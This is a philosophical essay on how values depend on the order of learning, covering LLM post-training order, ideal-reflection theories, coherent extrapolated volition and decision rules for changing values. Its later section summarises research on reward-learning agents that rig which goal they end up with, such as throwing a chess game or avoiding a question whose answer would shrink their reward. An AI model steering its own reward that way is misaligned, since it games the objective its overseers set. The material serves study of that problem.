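In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on answers to opinion surveys and controlled how often each of two groups' views appeared. Every model first learned to imitate example answers. Some then went through two more stages, in either order: preference optimization, which makes a chosen answer more likely than a rejected one, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own good answers. Models that had reinforcement learning last exaggerated the imbalance in their training data much less than models that had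 preference optimization last. Liu and colleagues conclude that the order of these two stages matters. But only the last stage used unbalanced data, so reversing the order also changed which method was used on that data.

Their other experiment shows more clearly that early preferences can persist. They started with 11 versions of one model, whose answers ranged from almost always Republican to almost always Democratic, and trained them further. Imitating a balanced set of answers brought them all close to neutral, but preference optimization on a balanced set left them near where they started. For some versions, no mixture of views in a final round of reinforcement learning could restore the balance. This training changed the models' opinions directly and did not necessarily improve their world models. It also had at most three stages, too few to show whether the opinions would have settled.

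## Ideal reflection and the many places it could end

Several theories define what is good for a person as what she would want after *ideal reflection*, an imagined process in which she learns everything relevant and reasons better. These theories give a single answer only if the process ends and every good way of carrying it out leads to the same values. They therefore face a problem if her values depend on the order in which she learns. The problem is deeper than when the order of training changes a language model's opinions, because the model's developers can try another order.

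### What a fully informed person would want

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. The marriage wouldn't benefit her. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, yet would love it. *Full-information theories* therefore judge what is good for people by what they would want if they were fully informed.

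In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt asked which desires would survive if a person repeatedly and vividly confronted all the relevant facts. In 1986 Peter Railton asked instead what a fully informed version of that person would want her *actual* self to want. These questions can have different answers for a hiker lost on a mountain. If she knew everything, she would not need a map, but she would want her lost self to have one. Rosati (1995) calls the informed version an *Ideal Advisor* in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*.

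David Enoch, a critic of these theories, asks why anyone who thinks that desires *make* things good should require those desires to be informed. Fresh batteries make a watch more reliable only because the time doesn't depend on the watch. Sobel answers that information lets a person's desire respond to the option as it is. That seems right for the marriage and the pineapple, but it makes disagreement between routes harder to resolve. When two watches disagree, at least one is wrong about the time, but if a person understands an option equally well after either of two courses of learning and wants it after only one, no independent fact shows which desire is mistaken.

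Michael Smith makes a bolder claim in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He holds that a person has a reason to do something if a fully rational version of her would want her actual self to do it. He also holds that fully rational versions of everybody would want the same things in the same circumstances, and he accepts that if they wouldn't, there are no such reasons. His view therefore requires that the different routes one person's reflection could take all lead to the same desires, and that other people's reflection lead to those desires too.

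### Lives that nobody can sample in turn

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. The part of the case that concerns order runs roughly as follows:

1. A full-information theory ranks lives by what a person would prefer if she knew accurately what each one would be like.
2. She can know some lives accurately only by living them.
3. Living one life can change what the next one is like for her.
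4. So her picture of the later lives depends on the order in which she lives them, and her preferences may depend on it too.
5. If no order is the correct one, the theory has no single ranking to offer.

The second step relies on much the same idea as Paul's argument about parenthood. Lives differ from ice cream at the third step. Sobel suggests that you could find someone's favourite flavour by cleaning her palate between samples, keeping her equally hungry and varying the order. This works because tasting a flavour leaves her largely unchanged.

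Rosati compares a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of stubborn insensitivity. Each life develops or suppresses the feelings a person needs to appreciate the other. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to adapt so completely to each that she had no character of her own on which to base a preference.

Sobel considers several ways to inform the adviser. The adviser could read a report of each life, but according to the second step, a report leaves out what she could learn only by living that life. She could instead live the lives one after another and remember them all. Suppose one life is that of a shepherd who has never left her valley. An adviser who remembers ten years in Tokyo can move to the valley, but she can't find out what it is like to know nothing else. Even five lives could be lived in 120 different orders.

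Sobel also rejects a model that seems to solve this problem with amnesia. The adviser forgets each life before she starts the next, so every life is her first, and all her memories return at the end. But her judgments may change over time, so she might rank the valley above the city as a shepherd and reverse that ranking as a city-dweller. When her memories return, she still has to compare the two lives from some point of view, and if she remembers the valley first, she may judge the city as a shepherd would. She can't just compare scores either, because the shepherd's 9 and the city-dweller's 8 aren't on the same scale.

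David Velleman raised a related problem in 1988. A person can learn the same facts as statistics, as pictures or as a story, and what she wants may depend on which she gets. Knowing "all the facts" therefore doesn't describe a single state of mind. Loeb (1995) adds more practical worries, according to *Against utilitarianism*, a reconstruction of the debate by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. Learning enough would take lifetimes, and a person's judgements might keep changing as she learned more. If the theory used only the science of her own day, what is good for her would depend on when she was born.

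Gwern thinks Sobel demands too much by assuming that the adviser must never err, a standard no ethical theory meets. A utilitarian might find a bomb that explodes only if a certain computer program eventually halts, and no general method can tell which programs do. Murphy (1999) suggests that a theory with a more modest information condition might avoid the objection. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, a review of Rosati's article, Norlin (1995) similarly suggests counting someone as fully informed when she knows everything she is capable of knowing.

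These replies may well show that an ideal adviser is possible, but they don't make her verdicts independent of the order in which she learns things. An adviser who can take in only part of what there is to know probably depends more on what she learned first. Allowing for mistakes helps only if at least one of her verdicts is mistaken.

*Against utilitarianism* also describes Stephen Campbell's thesis, in which the adviser compares lives in pairs and awards points. She could try each pair in both orders. If she always prefers the life she lived last, the two results cancel out and the lives tie. The tie is a clear result, but it doesn't match the preference she would have after either order.

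### Coherent extrapolated volition

Rosati also argues that a person may not care what her adviser wants. To understand how blunt criticism hurts someone's friends, an adviser needs empathy, but her wishes may leave a person without empathy cold. Yudkowsky tries to measure this kind of gap in his proposal for a very powerful AI. The AI would *extrapolate* each person, which means working out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the person they wish to be and had developed further alongside other people. It would then act where these extrapolated wishes agree. He defines three quantities, which he calls ad hoc and expects to replace:

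- **Spread** covers cases where a person's extrapolated wishes become unpredictable, intractable or random. If you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, your wishes about bananas have some spread.
- **Muddle** measures self-contradiction and inconsistency. If you wouldn't want a banana once you had one, but would complain if you didn't get one, your wishes are muddled.
- **Distance** measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to your present self, and how firm the steps were that led to it. At a short distance you would readily agree. At a medium distance you would need long education and argument before the wish seemed obvious in retrospect. At a long distance you would find it incomprehensible, as opposed to merely outrageous.

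When a person's values depend on the order of learning, reflection could lead her to many different sets of values. These needn't be muddled, and are often clear. The person with the banana is dissatisfied whatever happens, while someone whose values come from her path may be satisfied whichever path she takes. The amount of education required doesn't single out a path either, since she might accept either result after the same amount.

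Yudkowsky hopes that the wish to be a better person will sometimes reduce spread. For example, someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were nicer. But Yudkowsky accepts that the same wish can increase spread, because when someone hasn't decided what sort of person to become, millions of later decisions may depend on that choice.

*Coherence* is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, where those wishes have little spread or muddle and meet no strong disagreement. It differs from a majority vote because a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

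The proposal handles divergence in three ways. If humanity's course depends on decisions it hasn't yet made, the AI should leave the options open and wait. It should also require much less agreement to prevent something than to bring about a specific result. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't grasp. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Finally, if spread and muddle grow too large, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way instead of guessing.

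### Choosing how to reflect

All this assumes that someone has already chosen a method of extrapolation. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that choosing a method raises the same problem as choosing values. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist has to decide whether her ideal reflection includes reading it. Before reading it she would call it brainwashing, but afterwards she would say it had shown her a better way to live.

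She could look for a method that doesn't depend on her own attitudes, such as learning all the facts. But learning them in a different order might leave her with different values. Carlsmith points out that if no amount of ordinary knowledge can determine what a person should want for its own sake, complete knowledge can't either. A mind that knew everything might also be very strange. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of intricate patterns of light that his present self can't understand and that probably aren't conscious. His present self would rather have happy puppies, and it isn't clear why he should defer to the larger mind.

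If a person uses the method of reflection she now favours, she may be torn between several methods, or her choice may depend on something as trivial as what she had for breakfast. She may also be wrong about methods, since some people would trust a process that locked in their present errors.

Her remaining option is to use the method she would favour after ideal reflection, but she needs a method to find out which one that is. Requiring a method to approve of itself doesn't help. If someone brainwashed her into wanting only paperclips, she would probably endorse the brainwashing, because she would think it had shown her how important paperclips are. She could have ten copies of herself check each step for a thousand years, but it's unclear why she should choose those numbers over a hundred copies or a million years.

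Carlsmith concludes that a person's hypothetical selves can't settle what she should value unless she chooses to give them authority. They can warn her and show her things she has missed, but she must partly create her values herself. But he doesn't think anything goes. Few of her possible selves would want to maximise helium or eat as many bricks as they could, and she may have good reason to defer to what most of them agree on.

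One reader of his essay suggests that she could take small steps, with the self at each step approving the next. She might begin by getting some sleep and escaping any urgent danger, then let her rested self decide how to continue. This is sensible advice for the early steps, which almost any later self would endorse. But the reader admits that it soon stops helping, because the rested self still has to choose between kinds of reflection. Approving each step also doesn't guarantee that she ends up with better values, since the gambler who learned to love the casino approved of each step too.

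### One lake and two verdicts

We can test the main replies on one case, based on the imagined experiment with courses on animal minds and ecology. Suppose Nadia owns a lake where an invasive fish is eating the last of a native species, and she can either use a poison that kills only the invader or do nothing. If she takes the course on animal minds first, she ends up opposing the poison, because thousands of fish would die in pain. If she takes ecology first, she ends up supporting it, because the native species is irreplaceable. Either way, she finishes with the same facts, reasons equally well and stands by her verdict.

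One reply is to count only what all good paths share. If $U_p$ is the utility function that Nadia would reach by path $p$, then option $x$ is better than option $y$ only if

$$U_p(x) > U_p(y)\quad\text{for every path } p.$$

This rules out dynamite, which would also kill the native fish and which both selves reject, but it doesn't settle whether to use the poison. Considering more paths can't help, because each new path can only remove comparisons, and a single eccentric path can block a judgement that all the others share.

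She could let her possible selves vote instead. With two courses, the vote is tied. If the university splits ecology into two courses, there are six possible orders, and four of them begin with ecology. If her verdict still depends on which subject comes first, the vote is now four to two for the poison, although the split added no new information about fish. A vote needs a way to count paths, and counting course orders is a poor one because the result depends on how the university divides its subjects.

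A second reply lets Nadia's *present* self choose which ideal self to trust, much as someone appoints a trustee. We turned to ideal selves because the present self is ignorant and inconsistent, which is the obvious objection to letting it choose. The philosopher who proposes this reply answers that every candidate is already fully informed and coherent, so the present self only breaks a tie. That answer is reasonable, and Nadia gets a verdict if her childhood by the lake draws her to the self who would save the native fish.

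But the reply works only if she would choose the same ideal self no matter how she met them. If she would favour whichever one spoke first, the order problem returns, and the proposal's author accepts that such indeterminacy would defeat the proposal. Tie-breaking can also have alarming results. In his own example, a keen environmentalist's ideal selves include a conservationist, a green investment banker and an eco-terrorist, and her present self may find the eco-terrorist's life most appealing.

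A third reply is to keep options open, as Yudkowsky proposes. Nadia could move some native fish to a tank and postpone the decision. If she might still discover a painless poison, this is clearly better than rushing. But her two ideal selves already agree on the facts, so more study of those facts won't reconcile them. And if she has no tank and the native fish will be gone by autumn, waiting has the same result as deciding against the poison.

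The rule that warnings should count for more than recommendations doesn't decide the matter either, because both selves are warning her, one not to poison the fish and the other not to let a species die out. The rule favours leaving the lake alone only if we treat extinction as something she merely allows.

The last reply is that both answers are right, or at least that neither is wrong. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* defends this view about whole lives. If some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives may be incomparable, just as some heads are neither definitely bald nor definitely not. This reply describes Nadia's situation best because it doesn't require a mistake in either path. But if it is right, reflection gives her no reason to prefer one option, so she has to decide, as Carlsmith says.

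### Whether different people would agree

Smith's main evidence for convergence is that moral argument often produces agreement, and that we can often trace stubborn disagreement to some error, such as prejudice or blind deference to authority. Almost everyone now condemns slavery, for example, and many of its defenders held false beliefs about the people they enslaved. This shows that correcting errors can bring people together, but not that people who make no such errors, like Nadia's two selves, would always agree. Sobel argued against this kind of convergence in a separate 1999 paper.

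In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask whether future people will end up aiming at what is really best. They doubt that most people would both converge on the correct moral view and act on it. They are more hopeful about a future in which only some people reach that view and then bargain with everyone else.

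People with very different final aims can agree about health, peace and plenty because these are useful for almost any purpose. The wide agreement about them today therefore may not show that people's final aims would converge. It could even weaken as people became able to get whatever they wanted, because each would then spend less effort on shared means and more on their own ends.

Another optimistic reply is that people don't reflect alone. Yudkowsky includes growing up together in his extrapolation partly because other people can make us nicer. Conversation can bring people closer, but the view they settle on may depend on who spoke first. Suppose Ana gives the welfare of individual fish a weight of 0.2 and Ben gives it 0.8. They take turns speaking, and each time the listener moves halfway to the speaker's view. They both end up at 0.4 if Ana speaks first and at 0.6 if Ben does. Since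 they end up agreeing in either case, their agreement is no evidence that the order didn't matter.

In discussion with readers, Carlsmith guesses that different kinds of agent would disagree a lot, and that individuals' conclusions would be fairly sensitive to where they started. One reader objects that ethics is largely a matter for groups. Societies punish murder and theft whatever the offender values, and people who want to avoid punishment mostly comply. Punishment can produce common rules without common values, but it doesn't help people decide what they should want once nobody is killing or stealing.

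Compromise can achieve much more than common prohibitions if people care about different things. Suppose ten lakes contain the invasive fish. Five of them also have a rare native species, but only 10% of the invaders. An ecologist wants to save the native species, and an animal advocate wants to spare as many fish as possible from the poison. If they toss a coin for all ten lakes, each can expect half of what they want. If they agree to poison only those five lakes, the ecologist gets everything she wanted and the advocate protects 90% of the invaders.

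They don't have to converge for this to work, but they do need more than one lake. If Nadia's were the only lake, any gain for one of them would be a loss for the other. Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats, a danger that Moorhouse and MacAskill take seriously. Someone who doesn't care about fish could threaten to release the invader into more lakes unless the ecologist pays him. Everyone who cares about the lakes could then end up worse off than if no one had been willing to bargain.

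## Choosing when later values depend on the path taken

Suppose Nadia knows, before she enrols, that the order of her two courses will determine whether she wants to poison the invasive fish in her lake. By choosing which course to take first, she also chooses what she will want. The standard rule in decision theory is to maximise expected utility, but she has more than one utility function to choose from.

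### Three rules for one choice

Aneri faces the same problem in choosing between the police and a conservation job, and Pettigrew assigns numbers to her values. By her past and present values, life as a police officer is worth 2 and life as a conservation officer is worth 6. If she joins the police, she will come to value that life at 18. If she goes into conservation, her values will stay as they are.

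| Rule | Police | Conservation | Aneri's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present values | 2 | 6 | Conservation |
| The values she will have | 18 | 6 | Police |
| Past, present and future values, weighted equally | 7.3 | 6 | Police |
| The same mixture, with a weight of 0.2 on the future | 5.2 | 6 | Conservation |

*Humeans* support the first rule. They think a person has a reason to do something only if it serves one of her current desires. The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected with the example of someone who wants to eat a persimmon tomorrow but will soon lose that desire. Acting on it seems irrational. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* (2002) replies that Humeans can account for prudence as well as for acting on such desires. For example, most people now want their future selves to be satisfied. But that desire doesn't settle Aneri's choice, because she may want her future self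 to be satisfied only by things she already respects.

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that desire-based theories can't explain why reasons we will have later should count now. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, agrees with him in part and thinks future reasons sometimes have authority over present choices.

Judging a choice only by the values a person would hold later gives those values too much weight. By that standard, if a pill would make Aneri value staring at a wall at 20, she should take it and then stare at a wall.

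Pettigrew prefers a mixture. He treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, and gives each outcome $s$ the utility

$$U(s) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, U_i(s),$$

where $U_i$ is the utility function that self $i$ has in that outcome, and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. The probabilities come from the present self alone. His reason is that all the selves want accurate beliefs, so none can complain if the present self uses its best estimate, but a self whose utilities count for nothing does have a complaint. With this rule, Aneri should join the police if her future self's weight is above $(6-2)/(18-2) = 1/4$.

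Suppose an activist values life in her oppressive society at 2 and life in the freer society she could bring about at 6. She could instead give up and learn to love the oppression, which she would then value at 18. These numbers are the same as Aneri's, so if all selves get equal weight, the activist should give up. Pettigrew finds some conclusions of this kind monstrous. He therefore suggests giving less weight to selves whose values, on the matters at stake, are further from the present self's. Shared memories and beliefs can raise a self's weight, as can a past self's sacrifices.

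He thinks this stops a future self from deciding the choice just by having more extreme preferences, because the more extreme they are, the less weight it gets. That is true only if the weight falls fast enough. If Aneri's future self valued police work at 202 instead of 18, its weight would have to be at most 1/50 to keep her in conservation. Even a fivefold cut, from 1/5 to 1/25, would still send her to the police. Slow change is also a problem, because the activist could come to love oppression in a hundred small steps, each towards a self whose values are close to those she has at the time.

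### Binding a later self

Some people try to stop their later selves from acting on new values. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit gives the example of a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will one day inherit vast estates. He is a socialist and wants the peasants to have the land, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks, and tells her that a man without his ideals would not be him. Years later, having lost his ideals, he asks her to revoke it.

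Parfit thinks she should refuse. Someone who receives a promise can normally release the person who made it, but Parfit argues that the middle-aged man cannot, because he is, in a morally important sense, not the person she made the promise to.

The young socialist is right to bind himself if he should judge by his present values, but not if he should judge by his later ones. A rule that mixes the two also favours binding if it gives little weight to later selves whose values are far from his present ones. But the same rules apply to a young landlord who looks forward to evicting his tenants and fears that he will grow kind. If the numbers are the same, each rule has the same result for him as for the socialist.

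What seems to be missing is how the later self came to change his mind. If the nobleman simply got used to good dinners, his wife has no reason to listen. If he has found out that moneylenders take over most estates that peasants receive, she does. (In that case he may still want what he always wanted, and have changed his mind only about how to get it.)

### Being glad afterwards

People often justify a choice by saying they'll be glad they made it. This sounds sensible for deciding whether to go for a run, but Harman (2009), in *“I'll Be Glad I Did It” Reasoning*, objects to it in other cases. Pettigrew gives an example of the kind she discusses. Deborah has a virus, and if she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, she will have a different child, who won't be at risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love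 the child she has and be glad she didn't have a different one.

Her future gladness is a bad reason not to wait, because it would come from an attachment that doesn't exist yet, and she would be equally glad if she waited.

Pettigrew's mixture of present and future values gives the right answer in this case, which is that Deborah should wait. Suppose she now values having the child at risk at 2 and having the other child at 10, and will later value whichever child she has at 10. With equal weights on her present and future selves, having a child now is worth 6 and waiting is worth 10. But if caring for a sick child would lead her to value that child at 20, having a child now would be worth 11, which is more than waiting. To avoid that result, Pettigrew has to give her future self a weight below 0.44.

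Harman accepts the reasoning about the run, but Pettigrew rejects it even there, because it ignores present values and makes the wrong comparison. He imagines two pills that change your tastes. We can add numbers:

| Pill | Lemon sorbet | Chocolate ice cream | What comes with the pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 | Sorbet |
| B | −9 | −8 | Chocolate |

You should choose pill A, because you would love the sorbet that comes with it, whereas after pill B you would hate the chocolate. What matters is how much you will like what you get, given the tastes you will then have, and that is 8 with pill A and −8 with pill B. This holds even though after either pill you would prefer chocolate to sorbet, and so would favor the menu that comes with pill B.

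### Steering one's own learning

An agent that gives weight to its future values has a reason to acquire values that are easy to satisfy. If Nadia comes to side with the invasive fish, she can leave the lake alone, but if she sides with the native species, she has to buy poison and spend a week in a boat. So if she judges by her later values and dislikes work, she should study animal minds first, and her reason doesn't depend on whether fish feel pain.

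In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study this incentive in artificial agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. In their main example, a child asks a parent what career to aim for and adopts the first answer he gets. Success is easier in banking, so the banker's reward function always gives a reward of 10 and the doctor's always gives 1. The child knows his mother will say "banker" and his father will say "doctor", so he asks his mother first and gets 10 instead of 1.

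He would ask his mother even if doing so lost him a point, because he would still get 9 rather than 1. But asking his father would have scored 10 rather than 9 by the banker's standard, and 1 rather than 0 by the doctor's. He accepts a lower score by both standards so that he will be judged by the more generous one.

A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's behaviour can change the reward function it should expect to end up with, averaged over what might happen. It is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment determine how likely each reward function is to be the right one, and the agent can only learn about those facts. Formally, let $P(R \mid h)$ be the probability that the process gives to reward function $R$ after a history $h$ of actions and observations. The process is uninfluenceable if there are fixed probabilities $P(R \mid \mu)$, one set for each possible environment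 $\mu$, such that

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

The agent's actions can affect what it finds out about $\mu$, but not which reward function is right in $\mu$. The child's rule for picking a career can fall into either class, or between them, depending on what he believes about his parents.

| What the child believes | Riggable? | Uninfluenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| His mother will say "banker" and his father "doctor" | Yes | No |
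| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | No | No |
| His parents agree, and are equally likely to say either | No | Yes |

In the middle row, he has an even chance of each career whichever parent he asks, so he can't make the one he prefers more likely. But if his parents disagree, his choice of parent still determines his career.

Being unriggable is therefore not enough. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that will play white or black depending on a coin toss, with a reward for winning. Before the toss, the program can swap the two reward functions without swapping sides, so that it is rewarded for losing. The chance that it will be rewarded if white wins is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the program makes the swap, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

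An uninfluenceable learning process gives the agent no incentive to steer it, since nothing the agent does can change which goal is right. Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable with a counterfactual. Suppose people tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope in an hour. The agent can then write its own and put it in the envelope. It has no reason to do this if people instead tell it to maximise the reward function that *would have been* there if they had never switched it on, because swapping the function wouldn't change its goal.

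Nadia could similarly try to act on the values she would have had if the university had chosen the order of her courses. She would then gain nothing by enrolling in the lazy order, although the university's order may be no better than any other. However, Armstrong and colleagues note that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable process must settle a great deal in advance.

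### When free information does harm

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers expected utility. If the agent will learn $x$ before choosing an act $a$, then

$$E\big[\max_a E[U(a)\mid x]\big] \;\ge\; \max_a E[U(a)].$$

The agent could always ignore $x$ and act as it would have anyway, which gives the right-hand side. Choosing the best act for each $x$ does at least as well. Fred, for example, expects 0.7 if he must guess which box holds the diamond, but 1 if he can look inside a box first. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, note that the theorem requires the information to cost nothing and the agent's acts not to affect the probabilities of the states.

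The theorem also uses the same $U$ before and after learning. If learning $x$ replaces $U$ with $U_x$, the agent will choose $a_x$, the act that is best by $U_x$. By its present values, the agent then expects $E[U(a_x)]$ from learning, which can be less than it would expect without learning anything. The proof fails because the later self may not want to ignore what it learned.

Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that turns readers into egoists. Suppose an altruist is about to give away £100, and the novel mentions a charity that does 20% more good per pound than hers. With probability $p$, reading it will make her an egoist who keeps the money. By her present values, not reading is worth 100 and reading is worth $120(1-p)$. She should refuse to read it if $p$ is above 1/6, even if the book is free and everything in it is true. She could get round this by first giving the £100 to a friend,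 who would play much the same role as the nobleman's wife and donate the money to the best charity the altruist finds in the book.

Sometimes an agent even avoids asking a question whose answer it already knows. In one experiment by Armstrong and colleagues, the agent knows that both parents will say "doctor" if asked. Until it asks, its reward function is half the banker's and half the doctor's, so it can collect half of the banker's reward of 10. Asking would limit it to the doctor's reward of 1, so it acts without asking and scores 4.9 after a small penalty for moving. Under the doctor's reward function alone, the same behavior scores −0.1.

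### What refining values is worth

London and Mohseni prove a counterpart of Good's theorem for agents that think harder about what they value. In their example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange. They think of sharing it as one option, no better than fighting over it, until they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. London and Mohseni call this *value refinement*, in which an agent splits an act into finer versions and works out how much it values each.

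They make two main assumptions. The *refinement reflection principle* requires the agent's present utility for an act to equal the utility it expects to give that act after thinking. *Refinement uncertainty* means the agent doesn't know how the finer versions will compare and assigns zero probability to an exact tie. They also assume that thinking is free and that the decision to think is not evidence about anything.

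Suppose the agent splits its best act, worth $V_0$, into versions that turn out to be worth $u_1$ and $u_2$. If $q$ is the share of the act's probability that goes to the first version, then

$$E[\max(u_1,u_2)] \;>\; E[q\,u_1 + (1-q)\,u_2] \;=\; V_0.$$

The inequality holds because the better of two unequal numbers is always above their average, and the equality is the reflection principle. For example, if $q$ is one half and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, the act is worth 5 before the agent thinks and about 6.7 afterwards. If each round of thinking uses up a fixed amount of value and is less useful than the last, the agent should stop once the expected gain from another round falls below that amount.

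Refinement can also reveal an option that is best by both of two conflicting values, so the agent doesn't need to decide how to weigh them. London and Mohseni prove a similar result for two players whose interests are exactly opposed. If one player refines an act, both can expect to gain in the best equilibrium, as long as the changes to their payoffs are independent. They exclude games like chess, whose rules keep the players' interests opposed.

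The reflection principle rules out most of the hard cases above, because the agents in them expect their values to change. Aneri expects her utility for police work to rise from 2 to 18, and the young nobleman expects his ideals to fade. London and Mohseni therefore distinguish their results from transformative experiences. Their results concern commitments that the agent already endorses and then specifies more precisely.

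But the two assumptions don't guarantee that the agent has learned anything. Suppose Nadia is equally happy to poison the lake in spring or autumn, and values each at 5. A drug will raise one of these utilities to 7 and lower the other to 3, at random. She expects each utility to stay at 5 on average, and we can blur the numbers slightly to satisfy refinement uncertainty. According to the theorem, she gains 2 from taking the drug because she will pick whichever season she then values at 7, but she gains nothing by her present values. The theorem measures the gain by the later utilities, so it supports reflection only if those utilities are better estimates of what she cares about.

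### Judging the path instead of the destination

The nobleman's wife wanted to know how her husband had changed, and Nadia has the same question about the drug. Perhaps people should judge a change in values by how it happens rather than by the values that result.

In *Premise one*, the first main essay in a series on value change, Nora Ammann (2023) argues that people's values inevitably change. Nobody starts life with a complete picture of the world, so people meet situations they have no values about yet. She counts a change as genuine only if it could have gone another way. For example, a child who hates all violence might become a pacifist or come to think that only a powerful state can keep the peace. If the child could only ever have become a pacifist, growing up would just have revealed a value that was already there.

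On this account, every genuine change has alternatives, so the fact that a person endorses her new values can't by itself show that the change was acceptable. She might have endorsed the alternative too. Ammann also discusses Callard's idea of aspiration as a case in which people guide themselves to new values. The idea of self-guidance suggests some questions to ask about a path:

- Did the person know that her values might change, and roughly how?
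- Could she have stopped along the way?
- Did she change because of something she came to understand, which she could explain to someone else?
- Did anyone choose the route because the new values would be convenient for them?

Aneri does fairly well on these questions if she joins the police, because she has read the research on how such jobs change people and can resign. A reader who picks up Carlsmith's novel without a warning does badly. Anyone who lets Dracula bite her also does badly, because she can't change back. The child who asks his mother because bankers have it easy does badly on the last question, as does Nadia if she picks her first course to avoid a week in a boat.

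If Nadia has no such motive, both orders of her courses may be acceptable, so she can't use the criteria to choose between them. A path can also meet the criteria and end badly. The man who set out to love gambling knew what he was doing and could have stopped at any point for years. Someone who judges only the path has to accept his new values or add a criterion about what is worth wanting, which means judging the outcome too.

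A more basic objection is that the criteria are themselves values and may change along with the rest. Suppose a woman who thinks people should always be free to leave joins a religious order that prizes obedience. Ten years later, she may think her old criterion showed a lack of commitment. The change was unacceptable by that criterion but fine by her new one. She would need a further criterion to choose between them, which is the problem Carlsmith found with methods of reflection.

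She could try to protect the criteria by allowing only changes that the criteria themselves permit, as some countries do with their constitutions. Suppose she requires herself to wait 30 days before any major change in her values, including a change to this rule. If she shortens the wait by one day each time, she obeys the rule at every step and eliminates the wait after 465 days. She could instead forbid any change to the criteria, but then, like the young nobleman, she would be binding a later self who might have learned something.
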